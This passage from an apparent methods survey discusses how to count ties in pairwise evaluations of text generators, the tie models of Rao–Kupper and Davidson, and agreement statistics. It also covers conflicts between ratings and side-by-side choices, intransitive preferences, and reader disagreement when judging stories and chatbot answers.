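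Half-votes bring X's win rate closer to 50% but don't weaken the evidence for its lead. X has ten more wins than Y either way, and a standard test gives z = 1.20 with or without the ties, well short of the 1.96 usually required for significance. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured how far win rates in Chatbot Arena lie from 50%. For closely matched models, at the tenth percentile of model pairs, this margin was 13.3 percentage points without ties, 10.5 with half-votes and 9.3 with ties counted against the first model. Lee concludes that including ties increases the number of judgments needed, but Lee's formula treats every judgment as a full win or loss. Half-votes vary less, which almost exactly offsets the smaller margin in the example with X and Y.

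Counting ties as losses for the first system is useful only as a worst case. If the researcher had listed Y first, Y would have scored 30%, so whichever system comes first appears to lose. The last two rows of the table show the full range of X's score, from 40% if raters actually preferred Y in every tie to 70% if they actually preferred X.

The WMT organizers used to count a tie as a success for both systems. By that rule, X would score 70% and Y 60%. *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012) explains that they dropped the rule because it rewarded systems for resembling each other. Many of the competing systems were variations on the same software, so they often produced similar translations and tied. From 2012, the organizers divided each system's wins by the number of its comparisons that did not end in a tie.

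The best way to count ties depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher who wants to know which system writes better when a difference is visible can use the 57% figure. A company deciding whether to replace Y with X needs all three shares, because the switch would improve 40% of outputs, worsen 30% and make no noticeable difference to the rest. Publishing the three counts lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

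### Two models that allow for ties

The Bradley–Terry model gives probabilities only for winning and losing. Rao and Kupper extended it to include ties in 1967, and Davidson did so in a different way in 1970. Chen and colleagues, who built both extensions into their training method, trace them to different ideas about why people declare ties.

Rao and Kupper start from the limits of perception. A judge declares a tie unless the difference she perceives is larger than some threshold. With p for the strength of a system and t for the size of the threshold,

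P(X wins) = p(X) / (p(X) + t × p(Y))

P(tie) = (t² − 1) × p(X) × p(Y) / ((p(X) + t × p(Y)) × (p(Y) + t × p(X)))

If t is 1, ties never occur and the formula for winning is the Bradley–Terry model.

Davidson starts from a rule about choice, that the odds of X winning rather than Y should equal p(X) / p(Y) whether or not ties are possible. He also makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With v for how readily judges declare ties,

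P(X wins) = p(X) / (p(X) + p(Y) + 2v × √(p(X) × p(Y)))

P(tie) = 2v × √(p(X) × p(Y)) / (p(X) + p(Y) + 2v × √(p(X) × p(Y)))

For the 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, Davidson's strength ratio is simply wins divided by losses:

p(X) / p(Y) = 40 / 30 = 1.33

The Rao–Kupper ratio takes one more step. Setting the chance of winning to 0.4 for X and 0.3 for Y gives

p(X) / (t × p(Y)) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667

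p(Y) / (t × p(X)) = 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.429

Dividing the first line by the second cancels t and leaves the square of the strength ratio. That square is 1.556, so the ratio is 1.25. Multiplying the two lines gives t = 1.87. In Davidson's model, v is 0.43.

Both models reproduce the three counts exactly, so these data cannot show which is right. The ratios differ because Davidson's 1.33 is the odds that X wins when a judge has a preference, while the Rao–Kupper 1.25 is the odds that X would win if judges could perceive every difference. Odds of 1.25 correspond to a win rate of 55.5%, so under this model the 30 ties would split almost evenly if judges could perceive every difference.

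Liu and colleagues use the Rao–Kupper model to work out how forced choice changes the estimated strengths. They assume that judges who would have declared a tie choose at random. The 30 ties then split 15 to 15 on average, X wins 55 to 45, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives a ratio of 1.22 instead of 1.25. For systems of similar strength, their formula implies that the gap in log strength shrinks by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the tie rate between equal systems. A tie rate of 30% shrinks the gap by 9%, and a rate of 50% shrinks it by 25%. Forced choice therefore distorts strengths only slightly unless ties are very common. Liu and colleagues tested their approach on ties labelled by language models because they found few human datasets with ties.

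Researchers outside language technology have long used models of this family. Dras (2015), in *Evaluating Human Pairwise Preference Judgments*, recommended that language researchers borrow log-linear Bradley–Terry models from sensory testing, the study of how people judge tastes and smells. Davidson's model can take this log-linear form, with one extra parameter for ties.

### How ties change reported agreement

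Zheng and colleagues' study shows how much a published agreement figure can depend on ties. They collected votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on how six chatbots answered the 80 two-part questions in the MT-Bench test. The approximate kappas below assume that a judge answering at random would choose each available option equally often.

| | Agreement between people | Expected by chance | Approximate kappa |
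|---|---|---|---|
| First part, ties included | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |
| First part, ties excluded | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Second part, ties included | 67% | 33% | 0.51 |
| Second part, ties excluded | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |

Part of the gap between 63% and 81% comes from different chance levels. The rest remains after correcting for chance, because excluding ties leaves only the comparisons in which both people saw a winner, and those are easier.

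The 63% comes from 721 votes and the 81% from 479. If each of these votes compares two people's judgments, the two agreed in about 454 of the 721 cases. They named the same winner in about 388 of those and both declared a tie in the other 66 or so. At least one person declared a tie in 242 cases, and both did in only about 27% of them. People therefore agreed much more often about which answer was better than about whether two answers were equal.

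The same counts imply that about 21% of all answers were ties. At that rate, with wins divided evenly between the two sides, chance agreement is 35% instead of 33%, and kappa falls slightly, to 0.43. The correction was larger in 2012, when the WMT organizers stopped assuming that "better", "equal" and "worse" were equally likely and calculated chance agreement from the judges' actual answers. Raw agreement was 57% and chance agreement 40%, which gives a kappa of 0.28, compared with 0.35 under the old assumption.

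Studies of automated judges often report agreement rates that exclude ties. Zheng and colleagues' abstract says that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. With ties included, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched people's 66% of the time on the first part of the questions, compared with 63% between people. GPT-4 therefore still agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but both rates were well below 80%.

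### When people declare ties

Tie rates vary widely. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three sets of Chatbot Arena votes: 106,000 on text chats, 24,000 on answers that used web search and 30,000 on questions about images.

| Judgments | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Three arena datasets (Tang and colleagues) | 30–40% |
| Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 22% |
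| People judging MT-Bench answers | about 21% |
| Median pair of models in Chatbot Arena (Lee) | 11.4% |
| Median pair of closely matched models (Lee) | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1 judging arena conversations | 4.25% |

Some of this variation may come from whether a study counts "both bad" as a tie, and some from the models and prompts.

If a tie means that two systems are equally good, closely matched systems should tie more often. Lee found this pattern among pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes, where the correlation between the tie rate and the winner's margin was −0.575. Tang and colleagues, however, found that the chance of a tie hardly changed with the gap in the models' ratings, except among the 10% of battles with the largest gaps, where ties were 4% to 11% less likely.

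The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Both tie models predict that ties become rarer only slowly as the difference in quality between systems grows. The table uses the values of v and t estimated above.

| Ratio of strengths | Ties, Davidson | Ties, Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 to 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 10 to 1 | 20% | 11% |

In Davidson's model, a tie is only about 10% less likely at a ratio of three to one than between equal systems, similar to the effect Tang and colleagues found for their largest gaps. Lee's models were further apart. In the median pair, the stronger model won 82% of decided votes, a ratio of about 4.6 to 1. Starting from Lee's 21.1% for close pairs, the Rao–Kupper model predicts about 13% ties at that ratio and Davidson's predicts 17%. Lee observed 11.4%. Lee's main analysis covered only 34 pairs, six of them close, so this is a rough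 check.

Tang and colleagues argue that draws are better evidence about the prompt than about the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts, but difficulty otherwise made no clear difference. Draws were also 35% more likely on the most objective prompts, which may have only one right answer. They were less common on the most subjective prompts, possibly because people react more strongly to creative writing.

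Tang and colleagues also tested whether draws help to predict later votes. Arena rating systems usually move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. Ignoring draws in four such systems raised the share of results predicted correctly by 0.5% to 3% on average. Elo, the chess rating system, had the largest average gain, and its accuracy on the search data rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of results at random did not help, so the gain did not come simply from using less data. This small improvement suggests that treating a draw as proof that two models are equal can make ratings slightly worse.

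A high tie rate doesn't necessarily spoil a ranking. Levtsov and Ustalov took texts from five systems, chose winners with an automatic metric, and replaced a random share of the results with ties, counting each as half a win. With 50% ties, the resulting ranking still had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking by average score, though they needed more comparisons for a stable result as ties increased. But random ties are the favorable case, because they shrink every lead by the same proportion. If half of all results become ties, a 60% win rate falls to 55% and a 70% win rate to 60%, so the order stays the same. When some pairs of systems tie much more often than others because their outputs are similar, counting ties as half a win shrinks some leads more than others.

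### Asking how much better

Recording preference strength separates weak preferences from strong ones. It can also change the winner. Suppose the 70 decided judgments between X and Y divide like this:

| | Much better | Slightly better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X preferred | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Y preferred | 20 | 10 | 30 |

X wins more often, but Y's wins are more decisive. If "slightly better" is worth one point and "much better" two, each system gets 50 points. If "much better" is worth three, Y leads 70 to 60. Nobody can observe the right number of points, and averaging Likert-type ratings has the same problem.

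Researchers can avoid choosing the points by using a model with two thresholds, one for "slightly better" and a higher one for "much better". This extends the Rao–Kupper idea and works much like ordinal regression for ratings. But if both thresholds are the same for X and Y, the stronger system should lead in both columns, and here X leads in only one. The model can't describe these judgments with a single strength for each system, so the researcher has to report the result in each column.

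Most graded scales still allow ties because they have a middle point, such as "about the same" in Song and colleagues' study. A researcher can leave out the middle point and offer only "much better" and "barely better" for each text. A judge who sees no difference still has to guess, but she can mark the guess as weak. If 17 of the 30 ties became "barely X" and 13 became "barely Y", the researcher could report a forced-choice result of 57 to 43, or count those 30 answers as ties and recover the original result of 40 for X, 30 for Y and 30 ties.

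## Whether ratings and comparisons measure the same quality

If ratings and comparisons measure the same quality, a judge who rates text A above text B when she reads them separately should also pick A when she sees them together. Rounding can cause harmless mismatches, since two texts that deserve 3.6 and 4.4 both get a 4 but one still wins side by side. Reversals, in which the lower-rated text wins the comparison, are more serious because they can change which system a study recommends. Hiring more judges won't remove reversals if people judge different qualities in the two formats.

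### Five hundred pairs in both formats

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often ratings and comparisons conflict, using 500 pairs of chat answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments of each answer or pair and rounded the average ratings to whole numbers.

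| | Choice: equal | Choice: first answer | Choice: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and choices gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. Another 45.0% were tied in only one format, and 14.2% had opposite winners. When both formats gave a winner, the winner was the same 66% of the time. Wolfert and Kucherenko found a similar figure for videos, about 72%, although the same people used both formats in that study.

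Most of the mismatch therefore comes from ties, which arise differently in the two formats. Ratings tie when two averages round to the same number, without any rater deciding that the texts are equal. People making pairwise comparisons could choose "equal" but were asked to do so sparingly.

### The missing baseline

Two groups of judges would disagree somewhat even if both used the same format. To find out how much the format matters, a researcher has to repeat one format with new judges and check whether results differ more between formats than between groups using the same format.

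Bansal and colleagues came close to this when they compared a fourth person's choices with the majority choice of three others. The two agreed 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices is 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, almost identical. The comparison isn't exact, because a majority is steadier than one person, so two panels using the same format should agree more than 62.7% of the time. Even unrelated judgments with the table's tie rates would score 56% under this rule. The difference in format may well have caused some of the mismatch, but these data aren't enough to determine how much.

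Bansal and colleagues also varied which three of the four judges they combined, and the result had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. The 40.6% figure is therefore stable across combinations of judges, but this doesn't show that it is lower than the figure they would get by repeating one format.

Mismatches were more common among close pairs. The average gap in ratings was 1.58 points where the formats agreed on a winner and 1.28 where they picked opposite winners. Bansal and colleagues suggest that when two answers are close, judges fall back on the quality they care about most. Random error would produce the same pattern, since it takes less error to reverse a small gap.

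In a third format, people saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings ordered the answers differently from the separate ratings on 58% of the 500 pairs, nearly as often as the choices did. Both sets of ratings used the same scale, so either seeing the answers together changes judgments a great deal or both disagreement rates are mostly noise.

### Repeats with automated judges

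The closest recent repeats use automated judges instead of people. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models as judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while a single model wrote all six in the hard set. Each judge scored every answer twice, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. They also showed each pair in both orders, which provides the baseline that the human study lacked.

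| Judge and answers | Verdict changed when the order did | Scores and choices disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, easy | 14.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat, hard | 43.6% | 58.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, easy | 7.2% | 31.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, hard | 25.0% | 67.5% |

GPT-5-Chat's judgments conflicted between formats only somewhat more often than within one format. For Gemini-2.5-Pro the difference was large, so inconsistent choices alone can't explain the mismatch between its formats. However, a judge that repeats the same few scores will look inconsistent by this measure, because neither of two tied answers has the higher score.

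In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how much coarse scores contribute to the mismatch between ratings and comparisons. GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with its choices on 28.0% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B's on 23.3%. The researchers then had the models score out of 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. Conflicts fell to 22.6% and 14.9%. Coarse scores therefore explain part of the mismatch, but more than half of it remained for both models.

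### Each format favored its own model

The mismatch can affect which system wins. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and choices from GPT-3.5-Turbo, trained one scoring model on each, and used each scoring model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model on 553 new instructions. The table shows how many percentage points each selection method added to Alpaca's win rate.

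| | Selected by the model trained on ratings | Selected by the model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| People chose between answers | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| People rated answers | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The model trained on choices led by 5.9 points when people chose between responses and trailed by 0.7 points when they rated them. The 0.7-point gap is effectively a tie, because a win rate based on 553 instructions has a standard error of about two points. In the human evaluation, then, only choosing favored the model trained on the same kind of feedback.

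The pattern was clearer with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a different type of scoring model. The system trained on ratings won 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge gave ratings and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when it made choices. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training data, so each system had learned the judge's tendencies in one format. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings to wins and losses and trained both systems the same way, which suggests that the judgments caused it rather than the training method.

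### Judging alone and judging side by side

*The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) offers a psychological explanation of why preferences can reverse between separate evaluation, where people see one option, and joint evaluation, where they see several together. In four experiments, students judged options that were better on one attribute and worse on another, where one attribute was easy to judge alone and the other was hard. The preferred option could change between separate and joint evaluation because the hard attribute had more influence when students could compare options.

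Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) describes a well-known example involving two dictionaries. One has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other has 10,000 entries and looks new. A torn cover is obviously bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. People who see only one dictionary value the intact one more, while people who see both prefer the one with more entries.

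Adding something good to an item can even lower its rating when people judge it alone. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favorably than a set that had the same 24 plus seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, describe their close replication of this research as mostly successful.

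Something similar may happen with chat answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that two automated judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to answers that had lost a comparison, apparently because most answers look strong on their own.

### A detailed answer with a wrong date

Suppose a user asks how a lighthouse lens works. Answer P is short and correct, and mentions that a lighthouse first used a Fresnel lens in 1823. Answer Q explains the prisms, the rotation and the flash patterns in detail, but wrongly gives the year as 1832. On a scale from 1 to 5, P deserves 2 for detail and 5 for accuracy, and Q deserves 5 for detail and 3 for accuracy.

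Ines knows the date, so she spots the error in Q at once, but she can't easily tell how much detail to expect until she sees the other answer. Tomas doesn't know the date and notices a problem only when the two answers contradict each other and he looks it up. The weights below are invented to illustrate the consequences of these differences.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on accuracy | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
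| Ines, separately | 0.2 | 0.8 | **4.4** | 3.4 |
| Ines, side by side | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | **4.0** |
| Tomas, separately | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | **4.6** |
| Tomas, side by side | 0.3 | 0.7 | **4.1** | 3.6 |

Both judges reverse their preference, in opposite directions. Under the theory, then, whether comparison favors detail or accuracy depends on which of the two the judge finds harder to assess in a text seen alone.

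This may help explain a contradiction in Bansal and colleagues' paper. Its abstract says that raters favored denser answers and people comparing pairs of answers favored accuracy, but its first detailed example shows the reverse. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, naming each only once. Neither answer had a blank. Two of the three people comparing them preferred the longer one, and one of them called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison". Separate raters gave the longer answer a 2 for breaking the rules and the shorter one a 4. The raters apparently judged each answer against the instructions, while the people comparing answers mostly judged them against each other.

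Hsee's theory concerns whether people see the options together or separately, not whether they answer with a number or a choice. So rating several texts on one screen, as in *RankME*, is also joint evaluation. If only the display matters, side-by-side ratings should match choices better than separate ratings do. Bansal and colleagues collected choices and both kinds of ratings, but compared the side-by-side ratings only with the separate ones.

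### When an average rating misstates a preference

Ratings may also misrepresent preferences for reasons unrelated to display. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky base their argument on the economic theory of choice under risk. A system can write a huge number of different texts, so choosing a system is like choosing a lottery ticket whose prizes are texts. Economists call the benefit a person gets from a prize its utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility if her preferences satisfy four axioms:

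- Completeness: she prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- Independence: mixing the same third system into X and Y doesn't change her preference between them.

An average rating reflects people's preferences if those preferences satisfy these axioms, ratings measure utility, and utility can be compared between people. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that each of these conditions often fails.

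In their example for the first condition, a company prefers chatbot X to chatbot Y, and neither ever swears. If both start to produce the occasional slur, the company can't use either and becomes indifferent between them, which violates independence. A five-point scale also can't record how bad a slur is, because the worst possible text still gets a 1.

The second condition can fail because of rounding, even if the steps of the scale are equal. Suppose a judge rounds utility up to the next whole number:

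| | Utility of two texts | True average | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 2.9, 2.9 | 2.9 | 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| System Y | 2.1, 3.1 | 2.6 | 3, 4 | 3.5 |

X is better, but Y gets the higher average. This happens whenever rounding adds more to the worse system's average than to the better one's, and the difference (here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8) is larger than the gap between their true averages. The difference cannot exceed one point, so only systems whose true averages are within a point of each other can switch places. It is also likely to be small in practice, because rounding adds about half a point to each system if both systems' texts are spread over several categories.

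For the third condition, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite Craig Boutilier's 2003 proof that averaging across people is valid if they agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and give those outcomes the same numbers. Translation researchers can approximate this by showing judges a correct and an incorrect translation, but nobody can show them the best possible story. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that average ratings can't evaluate open-ended text. This conclusion is too strong, because Boutilier's condition is sufficient but hasn't been shown to be necessary. Judges who disagree about the best story might still produce averages that rank the texts correctly.

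### Asking for a probability instead

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose system-level probabilistic assessment (SPA) as an alternative. Each judge reads several texts from systems X and Y, ideally written for the same prompts, and estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that X is the better writer. Judges decide for themselves how much a brilliant or terrible text should count. The researcher averages the estimates and tests whether the result differs from 50%. To catch judges who misunderstand probability, the researcher can also ask for the chance that Y is better and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%.

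Ninety crowdworkers used both methods to evaluate stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci from smallest to largest. They read five stories from each source. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected people to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to ada's, and to have no preference between human stories and davinci's.

| Comparison | Average chance that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
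|---|---|---|
| Ada against human | 42.0%* | −0.82* |
| Babbage against ada | 68.8%* | +0.64* |
| Curie against babbage | 63.0%* | +0.32 |
| Davinci against curie | 57.5%* | +0.24 |
| Human against davinci | 54.4% | −0.39* |

An asterisk marks significance at the 10% level after correction for multiple tests. SPA gave all five expected results and ratings gave two. Ratings also put the four models in the expected order, and failed only because two differences weren't significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say this wasn't for lack of data, since every test had almost 100% power to detect the observed effect. That can't be true of the two non-significant results, because a result that only just reaches significance implies a power of about 50% for an effect of its size, and a weaker result implies less.

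The fifth expectation is also doubtful. It rests on earlier research in which people couldn't tell davinci's text from human text, but that doesn't show they like both equally. The crowdworkers may have preferred davinci's stories, and a non-significant 54.4% doesn't prove indifference.

SPA also has limits, some of which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. It measures how sure people are that one system is better, not how much better it is, and people become surer as they read more examples. It also needs many different judges. Averaging their estimates brings back the problem of comparing different people's numbers, because one judge may say 60% and another 80% when they are equally confident. The experiment didn't include ordinary pairwise comparison, so it can't show whether SPA improves on simply choosing between stories.

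### When choices go round in a circle

Pairwise comparisons can be intransitive. If a judge prefers K to M, M to L and L to K, no set of scores can represent her choices. Amos Tversky produced such cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people a series of gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps while the prize fell. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, they tended to ignore the small difference in odds and take the larger prize. When choosing between the two ends of the series, they took the safer gamble because the difference in odds was too big to ignore. Tversky had selected participants who showed signs of intransitivity in a first session, so the experiment shows that cycles can occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

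Comparisons of chat answers could also form a circle. Suppose K is dull and has no errors, L is livelier and has one small error, and M is livelier still and has two. A judge may overlook one extra error and pick L over K and M over L, but find two errors too many and pick K over M. Ratings can't form a circle, because numbers have a fixed order. But that doesn't make them more valid, since a rater's standards may shift just as much from text to text without producing a visible contradiction.

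Chance alone can explain most circles in real data. If a judge guesses on all three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are circles, so they occur 25% of the time. If she picks the better text 60% of the time in each of the two close comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will pick the best text over the worst 69% of the time, and circles will still occur about 22% of the time. To tell whether a circle reflects more than chance, a researcher has to repeat the same three comparisons and see whether it persists.

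Ties cause another kind of inconsistency. A judge may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. *TrustJudge* attributes most of the intransitivity in its data to such cases. These judgments are reasonable if the judge notices only differences above a threshold, as in the Rao–Kupper model. If A, B and C have qualities of 5.8, 5.4 and 5.0 and the threshold is 0.5, the judge notices only the gap between A and C. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise argues that this pattern can be valid.

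Feng and colleagues report that human preference too "lacks strict transitivity", but most of the inconsistency in their data comes from conflicting judgments of the same pair. Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 questions from each set. Each question had six answers, and each pair was shown in both orders, giving 30 judgments per question. To fit a single ranking, at least 2.2 of the 30 judgments would have to change on average on the easy set, and 6.5 on the hard set. But different people judged the two orders, and each time they disagreed, at least one judgment had to change. Those disagreements alone require 2.2 changes on the easy set and 5.0 on the hard set. Only about 1.5 changes on the hard set, and almost none on the easy set, could reflect intransitivity, and even those combine several people's preferences.

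*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proposes a test for real circles, but its result is weak evidence of them. If items are equally spaced in quality and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the share of circles should fall towards zero as the list grows, because most items are then far apart. When three automated judges ranked cases from homelessness services, the share stayed roughly constant. The same model also predicts a constant share if the added items come from the same range of quality as the old ones, because the gaps between items shrink.

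Consistent choices aren't necessarily accurate either, since a judge who always picks the longer text never produces a circle of preferences. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that Gemma-3-4B was far less transitive than GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking of texts was not significantly worse at matching human judgments. But across Feng and colleagues' 13 models, inconsistency and error rates had a correlation of 0.88. Those models ranged from weak to very strong, and stronger models may do better on both measures.

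Fixing the criteria in advance may prevent some inconsistency. Feng and colleagues had automated judges write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair. Contradictions between the two orders of presenting a pair fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. Researchers could also give human judges written criteria.

### A criterion outside both formats

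When ratings and choices conflict, researchers cannot use either to determine which is right. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, for example, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models measure qualities such as the negativity of campaign advertisements. Pairwise comparisons gave better measurements than plain scores from 1 to 9, but the standard of accuracy came from human pairwise comparisons, which may favor that format. Even by that standard, probability-weighted averages of the scores did better than comparisons.

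A fairer criterion is what happens when people use the text. Belz and Kow had readers find the right picture from a description. For a chat answer, a researcher could test whether users solve their problem or learn the correct facts.

The test should also reflect how people will see the text. A chatbot user usually gets one answer, so an advantage that is visible only next to another answer may not matter to her, whereas an editor choosing between drafts sees them together. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that people comparing options overestimate how differently they will feel about them later. A 2021 replication by Anvari and colleagues had mixed results, but its first study reproduced the original pattern. People comparing options overestimated the effect of differences in quantity, such as selling 80 or 160 copies of a book, but not of differences in kind.

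The pairs most worth testing are those where ratings favor one answer and direct comparison favors the other. A researcher could give each answer to new readers, who see only that one, and record which answer works better. If the higher-rated answer works better in 60% of these reversals, detecting this with 80% power takes about 194 reversals. At the 14.2% reversal rate in Bansal and colleagues' data, finding that many would require judging nearly 1,400 pairs in both formats.

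## Judging stories, chat answers and other open-ended text

Two careful readers can prefer different stories written from the same prompt without either being wrong, because there is no correct story to compare them with. Each judgment of open-ended text also takes minutes instead of seconds, so readers tire or skim. Factual errors in a long chat answer are hard to spot without looking things up. When two strong systems write about equally well, it takes many judgments to tell which is better.

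### Taste and carelessness

Readers can often disagree with each other and still show a clear overall preference between writers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of creative writing programs (MFAs) and three language models for excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt without labels and had to pick the better written one. In a second condition, the AI excerpts came from a ChatGPT model with extra training on each author's complete works.

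| Readers | Chose AI, prompted models | Kappa | Chose AI, extra training | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 with MFA training | about 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| 516 general readers with college degrees | about 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |

The 27% and 57% are converted from the published odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which are roughly the squares of the odds of choosing the AI text. For the 58%, for example, the odds are 1.38 and the square is 1.91, close to the published 1.87. Trained readers therefore chose the human text over prompted AI text about 2.8 times as often as the reverse, although the paper's wording suggests six to eight times.

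A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers given the same pair agreed barely more often than chance, yet the group preferred AI text far too consistently for it to be luck. Suppose, for example, that 57% of readers prefer the AI text in every pair. Two readers then agree 0.57² + 0.43² = 51% of the time, which is exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero. With enough judgments, a researcher can still measure the 57% precisely.

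The two groups preferred opposite texts when the models had no extra training. This is the most useful result, and pooling the groups would hide it. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences in five collections with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a model to predict preferences from 17 text features, such as sentence length and changes of emotion. The readers fell into two clusters. The mostly non-expert cluster cared more about readability and rich language, while the mostly expert cluster cared more about themes, rhetorical variety and emotional development. However, the experts and non-experts had mostly read different collections, so differences in the stories or rating forms may explain part of the split.

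Having the same readers judge a pair twice helps show whether they disagree because their tastes differ or because they choose carelessly. Suppose 60 of 100 readers choose story A over story B, and a week later they judge the pair again with the sides swapped. If the split reflects stable tastes, nearly all of them will make the same choice again. If each reader chooses at random with a 60% chance of picking A, only about 52 will, with 36 choosing A twice and 16 choosing B twice.

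A panel of only three judges can easily miss wide disagreement. Gehrmann and colleagues note that 39% of the papers in one survey used between one and five evaluators. For *Artificial Hivemind*, by contrast, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 ratings and pairwise choices on answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Those 25 people often disagreed widely.

### Stories rated alone and beside human ones

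*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) tested whether judges could tell weak stories from better ones. The study used 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with two stories of at most 150 words, one by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than current ones. Crowdworkers rated the stories from 1 to 5, with three workers per story. Some workers saw only human stories, some only GPT-2's, and others both stories for a prompt together. Three English teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all of GPT-2's.

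The table shows how far the human stories' average rating exceeded GPT-2's. The first column gives a range because different workers rated the human stories on three days.

| Criterion | Workers, separate tasks | Workers, side by side | Teachers, separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
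| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Seeing both stories made the difference much clearer to workers but did not make them agree more. Krippendorff's alpha was at most 0.20 in the side-by-side task, while it had reached 0.27 on one day when workers saw only human stories. A researcher who chose the format based on agreement could have picked the less informative one.

The side-by-side display may explain only part of the larger gap between the ratings of human and GPT-2 stories. In the separate tasks, different workers rated the two sets, so differences in their standards affected the comparison. The teachers also saw the stories separately and still found large gaps, partly because the same three people rated both sets. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers rated only one or two.

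Some crowdworkers barely read the stories. On average, 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time per task was under 40 seconds. The teachers took 70 seconds for a human-written story and 87 for one by GPT-2, because they tried to work out what GPT-2's strange passages meant. The teachers cost $187.50 per 200 stories, compared with $144 for crowdworkers.

Two of the teachers later discussed the cases where they had disagreed most about grammar, coherence or relevance. In about 20% of these cases, one teacher said her own earlier rating had been a mistake, and after discussion they agreed on 80% of the cases. Most of that disagreement was therefore not a matter of taste. For likability, by contrast, the teachers' alpha was slightly below zero, though on average they liked the human stories much more than the generated ones.

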